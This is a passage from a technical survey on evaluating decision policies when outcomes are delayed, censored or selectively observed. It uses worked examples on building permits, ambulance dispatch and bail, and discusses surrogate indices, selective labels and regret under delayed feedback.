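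Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring*, add this weight to existing methods for judging a new policy from old records. Their simpler estimator multiplies each term in the sum by $\pi_e(a_i \mid x_i) / \pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)$, the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action divided by that action's propensity under the old policy. They prove that leaving out the censoring weight makes the estimated survival too low, because the calculation treats the end of observation as a failure. In the example, leaving it out would give 24% instead of 96%. The raw permit rates had the opposite error because they counted open cases as successes. To predict the direction of the bias, an evaluator therefore needs to know how the software codes open cases.

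Their other estimator adds a model that predicts outcomes. It is *doubly robust*, so it stays unbiased if either the propensities or the outcome model is right. This protection does not cover censoring, and both estimators need a correct model of $G$. Both also rely on the assumption that, among buildings with the same features and track, when observation ends is unrelated to when a defect appears. This assumption fails if owners who find cracks sell their buildings and stop answering the office's letters.

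Kubota and colleagues tested the estimators in simulations with up to 10,000 cases, up to half of them censored. Larger samples did not remove the bias of the unweighted methods. The researchers then ran a test based on Starbucks customer records, in which the outcome was how long a customer took to buy something after receiving an offer. A model fitted to the records supplied the true answers, and the researchers cut some observations short according to the customer's income and age. Adding the censoring weight reduced the simple estimator's mean squared error from 216.7 to 11.8, and the doubly robust estimator's from 190.1 to 10.7. The weight more than tripled the simple estimator's variance but removed nearly all of its bias, which had been a much larger source of error.

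In the Starbucks test, the artificial censoring followed a formula that the researchers' censoring model could reproduce from the features available to it. This favoured the method, and the test therefore shows little about what happens when the censoring model is wrong. The benefit was also much smaller when the researchers used the estimators to choose a policy, as the best policy learned with the weights shortened the average time to purchase by only about 2% compared with the best one learned without them.

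Rare defects can also make the permit office's estimate much less precise. Under Kubota and colleagues' variance formula, each building adds about 76 times as much variance as it would with complete records when 96% of buildings are sound and only a quarter have long enough records. Weighting the defects instead usually gives a steadier estimate. The office counts a defect that appeared at age $T_i$ as $1/\hat{G}(T_i)$ defects and divides the total by the number of buildings. Neither method works when no record is long enough. If every fast-tracked building is two years old, $G(10)$ is zero, and the office must again borrow a delay distribution.

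### Delays that depend on the case

Censoring weights have to reflect which cases take longer. In the Brazilian audits, Henderson and colleagues expect that small municipalities will usually finish first and that complicated audits will vary more in length. Both expectations are plausible, but the researchers report no measured audit times.

An invented example shows what could go wrong. Auditors choose 100 small and 100 large municipalities, and 10 of the small and 30 of the large ones are corrupt, so the true rate is 20%. After a year they have finished 80 small audits and 20 large ones, and found 8 and 6 cases of corruption. The finished audits give a rate of 14%. Half of all audits are complete, but counting each finished audit twice still gives 14%. Weighting each group by its own completion rate gives the right answer:

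$$\frac{8/0.8 + 6/0.2}{200} = \frac{10 + 30}{200} = 20\%$$

Even this correction fails if audits that uncover corruption take longer than clean audits of the same size, perhaps because auditors need time to gather evidence. Henderson and colleagues present this as a research problem and have not tested a solution. They suggest that the system should learn how delays depend on hidden characteristics of each government while it learns where corruption is, and average over the possible results of unfinished audits. Partial findings from each year could also help. Auditing also changes how officials behave, so a result that arrives three years late may describe a local government that has since reformed.

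### Visits prompted by trouble

Some outcomes become known only when someone checks, and people check more often when something is wrong. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Irregularly-Spaced, Outcome-Dependent Observation Times*, studied this problem with dental records. Patients are usually advised to have a check-up every six months, but the gaps between visits ranged from 3 to 24 months, even for the same patient. The gaps varied with the dentist's recommendation and with the patient's oral health after treatment.

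An evaluator who adds up one score per visit may end up measuring how often people came. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish between two ways of valuing a policy from time 0:

$$\text{cumulative: } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \gamma^{T_j} R(T_j)\right], \qquad \text{integrated: } \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^{\infty} \gamma^{u} R(u)\, du\right]$$

In this formula $T_j$ is the time of visit $j$, $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose a building stays sound for ten years and scores 1 each time an inspector finds it sound. Without discounting, its cumulative score is 10 if inspectors visit once a year and 20 if they visit twice a year. Its integrated score is 10 in both cases because it measures years in sound condition. Chen and colleagues prefer the cumulative score when the reward is an event, such as an improvement after treatment, and the integrated score when it is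 a lasting condition, such as the depth of the pockets between teeth and gums.

The integrated version needs assumptions about the periods between visits, when nobody measured anything. The framework also assumes that the next condition and the next gap depend only on the present condition, the last gap and the latest action. This assumption still holds if a new crack brings the next visit forward, but it fails if an owner calls early because of a leak three visits ago that the current record omits. A fixed inspection schedule for both permit tracks would avoid much of the problem.

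### Outcomes visible only after some decisions

Waiting does not help when the decision itself prevents the outcome from appearing. A court can see whether a defendant released on bail returns for trial, but it cannot see whether a jailed defendant would have returned. Researchers call such data *selective labels*, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem is common well beyond criminal justice, especially where decisions screen people in or out.

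*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on people whom a human has already selected estimates the chance of an event only among such people. A model trained on released defendants therefore learns about the kind of people whom judges release. These people may differ from detained defendants with identical files in ways that the judge could see in court.

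*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and co-authors, 2017) proposed a way to compare an algorithm with judges despite the missing outcomes. The method, called *contraction*, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If courts assign cases almost at random, all judges see similar defendants. The evaluator starts with the people a lenient judge released, then treats those the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Everyone the algorithm would still release has a known outcome.

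In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them miss their court date. A stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000, and 140 miss theirs. The algorithm would detain the 100 defendants it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 900, and 60 of those had missed their court date. That leaves 800 released defendants and 120 missed dates, 20 fewer than under the stricter judge. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that Kleinberg and co-authors used contraction on bail records and found that algorithms could reduce reoffending more than some judges did.

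Contraction does not require the evaluator to guess any missing outcomes, even if judges act on information that is not in the file. However, it cannot assess an algorithm that would release people whom the most lenient judge jailed. It also cannot be used for groups that no judge may release, such as defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire, who may be ineligible.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes contraction as a heuristic and develops a more formal method. The method uses which judge is assigned to a case as an *instrument*, something that affects whether the outcome is observed but not the outcome itself. Depending on the assumptions, the method gives either an exact answer or a range.

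Old records may give a permit office only a range for the share of buildings with defects. Suppose inspectors visited 300 of 1,000 buildings and found 30 with defects. The other 700 might all be sound or all be defective, so the overall rate lies between 3% and 73%. If the office can defend assuming that the uninspected buildings are no worse than the inspected ones, the range shrinks to between 3% and 10%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops more refined versions of such ranges, which use the recorded features of each case but allow for the possibility that past decision-makers knew things nobody recorded. An office that plans ahead can do better by inspecting a random sample from both tracks. This costs money, but it is much easier to justify than releasing defendants at random.

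Some cases have no outcome to record, because nobody can inspect a building that was never built. Kubota and colleagues distinguish censoring from cases in which an earlier event leaves the outcome undefined, as death does for a patient's later quality of life. Under the permit office's statement of success, an abandoned project adds no defects, so a policy could appear safe merely by discouraging construction. The separate count of completed buildings would expose such a policy.

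### Inspectors with different standards

A complete ten-year record can still mislead if inspectors disagree about what counts as a serious defect. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence of such disagreement in inspections of restaurants, workplaces, mines, nursing homes and nuclear plants.

Suppose inspector A covers the north of the city and finds defects in 5% of buildings, while inspector B covers the south and finds them in 3%. The office cannot tell whether northern buildings are worse or A is stricter. If both score the same building $i$, its true condition $r_i$ cancels out:

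$$(r_i + \xi_A) - (r_i + \xi_B) = \xi_A - \xi_B$$

Averaging this difference over a sample of buildings shows how much stricter A is than B, but not which of them is right. To find that out, the office needs a more reliable check on some buildings, such as a laboratory test or a panel of engineers. Assigning inspectors to buildings at random can also reveal differences in strictness without double visits, though it takes more buildings.

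Henderson and colleagues suggest that a learning system could estimate each inspector's errors while it decides where to inspect. This becomes harder if the system also decides which inspector to send, because the single score it receives then mixes the effects of both choices.

The comparison could be distorted most if inspectors find a larger share of the defects in one track than in the other. Suppose they find 90% of the defects in fully reviewed buildings, where the files contain detailed drawings, but only 60% in fast-tracked buildings. After a full ten years, a true defect rate of 3% in fully reviewed buildings would be recorded as 2.7%, and a true rate of 4% in fast-tracked buildings as 2.4%, so the worse track would again look better. Hiding the track from the inspectors removes any prejudice about it, but the office must also give them equally detailed drawings for both tracks.

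### What delay costs a system that learns

If conditions stay the same, delay adds a limited cost. Imagine a bandit that stops using the worse of two tracks once it has seen enough results. If each result arrives $d$ decisions late, the bandit makes at most about $d$ extra decisions before it can act on the same information:

$$\text{regret with delay} \;\lesssim\; \text{regret without delay} + d \times g$$

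where $g$ is the average loss from choosing the worse track once. The extra cost does not grow with time, so it matters less and less as decisions accumulate.

If a dispatch system handled 200 calls a day, it would handle 6,000 during a 30-day delay. If the worse of two dispatch rules led to four more deaths per 1,000 calls, the delay could lead to up to 24 additional deaths. The permit office would handle about 100,000 applications during a ten-year delay, and a difference of one percentage point between the tracks could mean up to 1,000 additional buildings with serious defects. The office would have to continue under the same conditions for many decades before that number became small relative to the number of decisions.

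Delay can cost more if conditions may change in any way at all. One general solution is to run $d+1$ copies of the learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives its last result before its next turn. If the regret of one copy over $n$ decisions grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, the total over $T$ decisions grows no faster than

$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{d+1}} = \sqrt{(d+1)\,T}$$

Delay therefore multiplies the upper limit on regret by $\sqrt{d+1}$, or about 316 in the permit case. Actual regret could be far lower, but the limit is too loose to give the office any practical assurance.

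Public services also break the assumptions behind many results about delayed feedback. Henderson and colleagues point to delays that depend on the case, which earlier work such as a paper by Vernade and co-authors left out. They also note that many methods for changing conditions required the designer to know in advance how much would change or how many decisions there would be. They wrote that nobody had studied changing conditions together with decisions made in batches, although agencies often face both.

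The calculation for stable conditions also assumes that every result eventually arrives. If owners repair a quarter of the serious defects in fast-tracked buildings without telling the office, the 4% rate will look like 3%, and the system will not learn that full review is safer however long it runs.

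## Choosing an early measure to stand in for the late outcome

The permit office will not know how its 2028 decisions turned out until 2041, but it will have to decide long before then whether to keep the new policy. It could compare policies on earlier results, such as defects in the first two years, failed site inspections or complaints from owners. An early measure like these is useful only if a policy that improves it also improves the late outcome. A measure can predict the late outcome well for individual cases without meeting this condition.

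Offices usually have several early measures, and these can disagree. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Surrogate Index* that researchers tend to play down early results that are not statistically significant and weigh the rest informally. They propose instead weighting each measure by how well it predicted the late outcome in the past.

### Building a surrogate index

Statisticians call an early measure used in this way a *surrogate*. The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from a new trial and contains each case's action $W$ (1 for the new policy, 0 for existing practice), its background features $X$ and its early measures $S$, but not yet its late outcome $Y$. The second is a file of older cases with $X$, $S$ and $Y$. The older file need not show which action each case received. The evaluator then takes four steps:

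1. Fit a model on the old cases that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and background features. The prediction is the *surrogate index*.
2. Run the new trial until the early measures are available.
3. Use the model to predict the late outcome of every case in the trial.
4. Subtract the average prediction under existing practice from the average prediction under the new policy.

In symbols, the index and the estimated effect are

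$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, X=x, P=O], \qquad \hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{W_i=1}\hat{\mu}(S_i,X_i) - \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{W_i=0}\hat{\mu}(S_i,X_i)$$

where $P$ is $O$ for the old, observational data and $E$ for the new experiment, and $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of trial cases under each policy.

One example from Athey and colleagues is a trial of smaller classes, with test scores as early measures and high-school graduation as the late outcome. Suppose (the figures are invented) that in old school records each extra point in maths goes with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2.5, the index predicts a rise in graduation of $5 \times 0.4 + 2.5 \times 0.6 = 3.5$ percentage points.

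This prediction equals the true effect on average under three assumptions. The first is that, among cases with the same background features, the choice of action in the trial is unrelated to how the case would turn out:

$$W \perp\!\!\!\perp \big(Y(0),Y(1),S(0),S(1)\big) \mid X,\ P=E$$

Here $Y(1)$ is the outcome a case would have under the new policy, $Y(0)$ is the outcome it would have under existing practice, and $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". A trial that assigns cases by lottery meets this condition by design.

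*Surrogacy*, the second assumption, is much harder to satisfy:

$$W \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S, X,\ P=E$$

Surrogacy requires that, once you know a case's early measures and background, learning which action it received does not improve your prediction of the late outcome. In practice, this means the action can affect the outcome only through the early measures. If test scores were the only early measure, smaller classes would violate surrogacy if they taught children to persevere and perseverance raised graduation rates without affecting test scores.

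The third assumption, *comparability*, is that the old relation between early measures and outcome still holds in the trial:

$$P \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S, X$$

The old file must also contain cases similar to every kind of case in the trial. Athey and colleagues point out that earlier work on surrogates assumed comparability without saying so.

Surrogacy can also fail when the decision affects the outcome only through the early measure. Suppose that patients who live near a hospital are both easier to reach in time and more likely to survive, and that nobody records the distance. A dispatch policy that reaches more patients in time will do so partly by reaching more distant ones. Its on-time patients will then live further from a hospital, on average, than those under the old policy, and a smaller share of them will survive. The index would still predict the old survival rate for them.

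Athey and colleagues prove that evaluators cannot use the data to refute the three independence conditions while the trial's late outcomes are missing. Evaluators therefore have to justify the conditions using knowledge of the service, or earlier trials that ran long enough to check them.

### Predicting nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a trial whose long-term result was already known. In the late 1980s, California ran Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a job assistance programme for welfare recipients. The research organisation MDRC tested it by randomly assigning people, and later researchers followed them for 36 quarters. In Riverside, the site with the largest effects on earnings, 4,405 people were in the programme group and 1,040 in the control group. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment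 rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results to imitate an evaluator who could not wait for them. They fitted the index on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The early measures were employment, earnings and receipt of welfare in the first few quarters. They compared the index with a naive estimate, which uses the average effect so far as the average effect over all nine years.

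| Quarters of data | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Actual effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the naive estimate was almost twice the true figure after six quarters. The index was much more accurate because the old records showed how strongly an early job predicts later employment. It also used six quarters of data to predict an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, close to the actual gain of $249.

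According to Athey and colleagues, the index also reduced the standard error by 35% compared with waiting for the real outcomes. It can be more precise because it leaves out the variation in people's later careers that their early results do not predict. The added precision is useful only if surrogacy holds, because otherwise the evaluator gets a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

Several features of the test favoured the index. The outcome was the average over all 36 quarters, so it included the six quarters used to predict it. Athey and colleagues also knew the answer when they judged six quarters to be enough. An evaluator who stopped after three would have reported 4.2 points, about a third too low. The researchers also had the full records, which an evaluator in 1990 would not have had, so they could test surrogacy directly by checking whether programme membership still predicted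 the outcome after accounting for the early measures. With three or fewer quarters of early measures, it clearly did.

Comparability was harder to satisfy because the people in Riverside differed substantially from those at the other sites in ethnicity and work history, and because Riverside pushed people to take any job while the other sites put more emphasis on training. The index still produced a close estimate. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalyzes the GAIN data with a regression method suited to large numbers of imperfect measures, and finds that the estimate gets closer to the truth as the researchers add more quarters and more kinds of measure.

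Results from one programme in one state cannot show how many quarters are enough elsewhere. Athey and colleagues propose a "library" of indices, where researchers would record the smallest set of early measures that has matched the long-term results of several trials. Job training could have such a library soon because many governments have run trials of it, but a library for building permits would have to start from nothing.

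### Faster ambulances that save fewer people

Suppose the city in the dispatch case compares two policies using an index with a single early measure, arrival within eight minutes. All the figures are invented. Policy A, the existing practice, reaches 70% of the most serious calls in time, and 12% of those patients survive, compared with 6% of the patients it reaches late. Policy B reaches 85% in time by sending less skilled crews who are closer. Under B, 10% of the patients reached in time survive, compared with 4% of the rest.

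| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reached in time | 70% | 85% |
| Survival if in time | 12% | 10% |
| Survival if late | 6% | 4% |
| Overall survival | $0.70 \times 12\% + 0.30 \times 6\% = 10.2\%$ | $0.85 \times 10\% + 0.15 \times 4\% = 9.1\%$ |
| Survival predicted by an index fitted on A | 10.2% | $0.85 \times 12\% + 0.15 \times 6\% = 11.1\%$ |

The index predicts that B will save nine more patients per 1,000, but B actually loses eleven more. Collecting more data would only make the city more confident in the wrong prediction.

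This is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which an action improves the early measure, the early measure improves the outcome, and the action still makes the outcome worse (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*). Arriving in time helps patients under both policies, but B also has another effect, which the index cannot measure.

Athey and colleagues give a formula for the error that a violation of surrogacy causes, meaning the true effect minus the estimated one:

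$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big\{\mu(S,1,X)-\mu(S,0,X)\big\}\cdot\frac{\rho(S,X)\,(1-\rho(S,X))}{\rho(X)\,(1-\rho(X))}\right]$$

Here $\mu(S,w,X)$ is the average outcome of cases with given early measures under action $w$. The share of those cases that received the new policy is $\rho(S,X)$, and $\rho(X)$ is the same share without taking the early measures into account. The part in braces is the effect that bypasses the early measures, which is −2 percentage points in the dispatch example whether the ambulance is on time or late. The fraction is close to 1 when the early measures barely predict which action a case received. It averages 0.97 in a trial that splits patients equally between A and B, so the formula gives an error of −1.94 points. The other −0.06 points arise because the city fitted its index on A's crews alone, which also violates comparability.

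The city could use the same reasoning to work out how wrong the index might be. If the medical director can argue that crew skill changes survival by no more than half a percentage point at a given response time, B's true effect lies between +0.4 and +1.4 points, and B is the better policy. With a limit of 2 points, the range is −1.1 to +2.9, so either policy could be better. With no limit, the bounds that Athey and colleagues derive for yes-or-no outcomes run from about −21 to +21 points, even if the old relation holds for the trial's patients as a whole.

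Another remedy is to add early measures that cover the missing path. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advert that raises clicks without making anyone want the product. An index based on clicks alone would overrate the advert, but one that also included time spent on the seller's website would be less likely to do so. Adding crew skill to the city's index would not work if A's records don't include any less skilled crews, because the model would have no data on how their patients fare. A better choice would be whether the patient has a pulse on reaching hospital. This reflects both speed and treatment, and the old records include patients with and without a pulse.

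### What response times tell us about survival

How much ambulance response time affects survival depends heavily on the patient. The clearest evidence concerns cardiac arrest. *Effect of reducing ambulance response times on deaths from out of hospital cardiac arrest* (Pell et al., 2001) analysed more than 10,000 arrests in Scotland, in which about 6% of patients left hospital alive. It estimated that reaching 90% of patients within eight minutes would raise survival to 8%, and that doing so within five minutes would raise it to 10% or 11%.

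Most emergency calls are not cardiac arrests. In *Paramedic Response Time*, Pons and colleagues (2005) studied a broad mix of emergency patients in one American city and found no survival benefit from meeting an eight-minute target. They did find a benefit from arriving within four minutes for patients at medium or high risk of death. If this pattern is general, the eight-minute score in the dispatch case rewards the wrong improvements. The system gets no credit for cutting a response from seven minutes to four, which may save a life, but gets a full point for cutting one from nine minutes to seven, which may make no difference.

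Comparisons of fast and slow responses can also mislead because dispatchers send ambulances fastest to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die however quickly help comes. This can hide a real benefit of speed. Wilde (2013) addressed this in *Do Emergency Medical System Response Times Matter for Health Outcomes?* by using differences in response time that came from the patient's distance to the ambulance base. She found that slower responses increased deaths. Her method assumes that distance affects survival only through response time, which is doubtful if people in remote places are older or live further from a hospital.

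Response time seems a reasonable proxy for cardiac arrest and a weak one for emergency calls in general. But these studies measured the effect of speed with the crews and dispatching rules of the time, so they cannot show what happens when a learning system gains speed by giving up something else, as policy B did.

### Testing whether a proxy ranks actions correctly

A proxy used to evaluate a policy must rank *actions* correctly. Analysts often justify a proxy by showing instead that people who score well on it also tend to have good outcomes. The proxy in the dispatch example passes that test, since patients reached in time survive more often, but showing that it ranks actions correctly requires a different test.

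In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) make this the first step of a protocol for choosing a bandit's reward when the real outcome arrives weeks later. They work at Thumbtack, an American online marketplace, and their bandit chooses which marketing message to send to which customer. The outcome is whether the customer takes a valuable action, such as making a purchase, within 30 days.

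The first step is to calculate the average proxy and the average outcome for each action, and check whether the two averages rise together. The researchers used two simulations to show that the correlation across people can be high even when the proxy ranks the actions wrongly. In the first, the worst action got the largest artificial boost to its proxy. The proxy and the outcome had a correlation of +0.77 across people but −1.0 across actions, meaning that the proxy ranked the actions in exactly the wrong order. A policy that followed the proxy did 50% worse than choosing at random and 67% worse than always using the best action. In the second simulation, the boost favoured the best action. The correlation across people was almost the same, at +0.80, but the correlation across actions was +1.0 and the policy found the best action.

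They also produced the paradox by training a classifier on public data about forest types and using its confidence as the proxy. They then gave increasing weight to rare types, a common adjustment when some categories have few examples. Without the adjustment, following the proxy was 50% more accurate than always guessing the most common type. With the strongest adjustment, it was 83% less accurate, and the correlation across actions fell from +1.0 to −0.82.

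The same forest experiment shows a weakness in the test. At the middle setting, following the proxy was already 27% worse than the best fixed guess, but the correlation across actions was still slightly positive, at +0.21. This supports the caution of Lee and colleagues, who present a negative correlation as a reason to stop and a positive one only as permission to go on to a live test.

The remaining steps of the protocol ask whether the system is worth having and how soon anyone could know:

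- Compare the contextual bandit with simpler policies, such as always using one action. In simulations where no action suited some people better than others, the bandit still beat random choice by 11.6%, but only because it avoided the poor actions. It did not beat the best single action.
- Check how often the reward arrives. When the researchers simulated two equally accurate rewards, one visible in every case and the other in only 10%, a single estimate from past records rated them as equal. When they replayed the records step by step, the bandit with the frequent reward was up to 50 percentage points ahead in the early stages.
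- Check that the margins of error are honest and that the past records contain enough of the actions the new policy would take.
- Add up the delays. In one simulation, a bandit whose reward took 14 days to arrive had still not settled on a good policy after 60 days. The wait for the final outcome comes on top of this, and a larger number of cases does not shorten it.

The evidence from Thumbtack's own customers is weaker. The company had been training its bandit on a same-day signal whose correlation with the outcome across messages was about −0.8, so the bandit was apparently favouring the messages that worked worst. But there were only five messages, and ordering them at random would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time. Lee and colleagues treat the result as a warning rather than proof. A later live test with a reward chosen by the protocol had no overall effect on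 the business, which they attribute to messages that hardly differed for most customers. They did not randomly assign customers to the new or old reward, which would have tested the protocol directly.

Another reason the first step would be difficult for a public service is that it requires late outcomes for several actions. The permit office has only two tracks, and one of them is new. A marketing team, by contrast, can try five messages and know the results within a couple of months. An ambulance service might do something similar by comparing many past changes to its dispatch rules, if it had recorded survival after each one.

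### When an early measure guides the decisions

A proxy is riskier when a learning system uses it to choose actions than when an evaluator uses it to compare two policies. Only the errors in two predictions can affect the evaluator's comparison, but a system that searches many policies for the highest predicted outcome will tend to pick those whose early measures most overstate their real results.

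A job-search trial in Jordan illustrates the opposite danger, that a system may overlook an action whose benefits come late. In *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, Caria and co-authors (2020) offered Syrian refugees and local jobseekers a small cash grant, information or psychological support. During the trial, an algorithm learned which option seemed to work for which kind of person and assigned later participants accordingly. It was set to increase employment six weeks after the offer, because the results had to arrive in time to adjust later assignments. The researchers surveyed people again after two and four months.

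All three kinds of help had small immediate effects. After four months, though, the cash grant had a sizeable effect on the refugees' employment and earnings. An agency that stopped at six weeks could have concluded that cash hardly worked. The researchers could detect the later effect because they kept assigning some participants to every option and surveyed them again later. The algorithm did not use the later surveys, so it could not have learned to give more people cash because of its four-month effect. ARMMAN's SAHELI system in India also relies on an early measure, since it aims to keep mothers listening to health messages and does not learn from data on their health.

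A surrogate index can sometimes guide decisions well. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used one to decide which digital subscribers of the *Boston Globe* should receive a discount. The aim was to increase long-term revenue, and the early measures were six months of revenue and reading habits. In the first experiment, on about 45,000 subscribers, some people paid $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. When the researchers later compared a targeting policy based on the index with one based on actual long-term revenue, they found no statistically significant difference and could rule out a large loss from using the index. The index also did better than simple short-term proxies.

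The researchers used the resulting policy in a second experiment, on about 95,000 subscribers, and kept assigning some offers at random so that they could update it. They estimate their approach was worth $4 million to $5 million over three years. Choosing a policy can be easier than measuring its effect, because an index that misstates the size of the benefit may still identify the right people. Yang and colleagues prove that finding the best policy requires somewhat weaker conditions than estimating an average effect. Newspaper subscriptions are also a favourable case because early revenue is part of long-term revenue, the discount ended well before the six months were over, and there are plenty of past subscribers to learn from.

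### Combining short trials with long records

The surrogate index uses old records only to learn how early measures relate to the late outcome. Several alternatives use other kinds of data, and each replaces the index's assumptions with different ones.

If a service already knows some late outcomes under each policy, it does not need surrogacy. Wu and colleagues fit a separate prediction for each action:

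$$\tilde{m}_a(x,s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x, S=s, A=a, R=1]$$

Here $A$ is the action and $R$ is 1 if the late outcome is known. In the dispatch example, if the city linked hospital records for a fraction of B's patients, it would learn that B's survival rates are 10% and 4%. It could then apply those rates to all of B's patients and get the correct 9.1%. The method assumes that among patients with the same features, early measures and policy, those with known outcomes are no different from the rest. It also needs some known outcomes for every kind of case. The permit office couldn't use it in 2030, because no fast-tracked building will have a ten-year record by then.

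Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, learn a policy from both early measures and the few known outcomes. Using only the known outcomes gives erratic results, and using only the early measures gives biased ones if they do not match the real aim. Their method starts with predictions based on the early measures and corrects them wherever the real outcome is known. The correction removes the bias, and the early measures reduce the random error. They assume that the chance of knowing the outcome depends only on the case's background features. That would be wrong in a service where a bad early result makes people drop out of contact, a possibility Wu and colleagues allow for.

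Organisations that have run many experiments can instead use those to predict late effects. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, treat each past experiment as a single observation and fit a regression that predicts its effect at a late date from its daily effects up to an early date. To predict the late effect of a new experiment, they use only the past experiments whose early effects were most similar to its own.

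Hartog and colleagues use data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict the effect on day 55 from the first 20 days. They also found reason to doubt the surrogate index in this setting. If its assumptions held and the relation were linear, the effects of an experiment and the ordinary level of the outcome should follow the same trend over time, but a statistical test firmly rejected this ($p = 2.3 \times 10^{-5}$). One likely reason is that many online experiments continue after the early measurements, so the treatment keeps affecting people in ways those measurements cannot capture. The DoorDash records contain only averages for each experiment, so they could compare their method with simplified versions of the surrogate index but not with the original.

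This method could in principle detect a policy like B if earlier experiments had also gained speed by using less skilled crews, because the data would then include their early gains and late losses. The evaluator would have to match experiments by type as well as by early effects, though, because a policy that gained the same speed by parking ambulances in better places would look identical in the first weeks. The greater obstacle is that the regression needs at least as many past experiments as early measurements, and usually far more, while few public services have completed even ten.

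A fourth approach is meant for policies that keep acting on the same person or object over a long period, perhaps with actions that nobody has used before. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024), in *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, observe the new policy for a short time and predict its long-term result from complete histories under older policies. Their simpler method fits a regression from the first part of each old history to its final result. It can give more weight to histories that resemble those under the new policy:

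$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i \hat{w}(h_i)\,\big(f(h_i) - G_i\big)^2, \qquad \hat{w}(h) = \frac{\hat{P}_{\text{new}}(h)}{\hat{P}_{\text{old}}(h)}$$

In this formula, $h_i$ is the early history of case $i$, $G_i$ is its total reward over the full period, and $\hat{w}$ is how much more common such a history is under the new policy than under the old ones. A second method models how one state leads to the next and uses the model to project the rest of the period. Nam and colleagues report that both methods made more accurate predictions than earlier methods in simulations of HIV treatment, kidney dialysis and battery charging.

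The old records must contain the states that the new actions lead to, but not necessarily the actions themselves. The reward must also depend only on the state. A city maintaining its bridges could use the method to judge a new repair technique if a repaired bridge soon had the same measurable condition as some bridge in the old records. If the technique left corrosion that inspectors do not measure, the method would fail for much the same reason as the index did with policy B.

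| Method | Data it needs | What must be true | Permit office in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index (Athey and colleagues) | Old cases with early and late results | The decision works only through the early measures, and the old relation still holds | Possible, but blind to faults that early checks miss |
| Partly known outcomes (Wu and colleagues) | Some late results under every action | Cases with known results are like similar cases without them | Impossible until the first fast-tracked buildings are ten years old |
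| Past experiments (Hartog and colleagues) | Many completed experiments | The new experiment resembles some of the old ones | Impossible unless many offices pool their trials |
| Short to long histories (Nam and colleagues) | Full histories under older policies | Old records cover the states the new policy reaches, and results depend only on the state | Possible if inspections record each building's condition in enough detail |

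Unrecorded differences between cases can bias estimates from the old records that these methods rely on. For example, if healthier people both respond well to an early treatment and live longer, an index built from ordinary medical records will exaggerate what improving the early response can achieve. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) instead builds the index from many past experiments, so that it reflects changes the experimenters made rather than existing differences between people. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) uses the early outcomes as evidence of the unrecorded differences, to correct the comparison in the long-term records. This avoids assuming that the decision affects the late outcome only through the early measures, but the early outcomes must carry enough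 information about the unrecorded differences.

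## Attributing an outcome to a decision

Even when every late outcome has been recorded, the record alone does not show that a decision did any good. For example, the log may show which ambulance the system sent and that the patient was alive 30 days after the call, but the patient might have lived whichever ambulance it had sent.

Researchers use "credit assignment" to mean two things. In reinforcement learning, it usually means spreading a late reward over the actions that came before it, so that an algorithm can learn which ones to repeat. In evaluation, it means working out whether an action caused the outcome. An algorithm can spread the reward well and still be wrong about which actions caused the outcome.

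### How an algorithm spreads a late reward

Most algorithms judge an action by its *return* $G_t$, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. The average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and following policy $\pi$ from then on, is the *action value*:

$$q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid S_t=s, A_t=a\right]$$

The simplest way to estimate an action's value, called Monte Carlo, is to wait until the end of each case and average the returns that followed the action. The estimate is right on average, but chance events after the action also affect each return, so the method needs many cases.

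*Temporal-difference learning* does not wait for the end. After each step, it moves its estimate for the previous state a little towards the reward it has just received plus its own estimate for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

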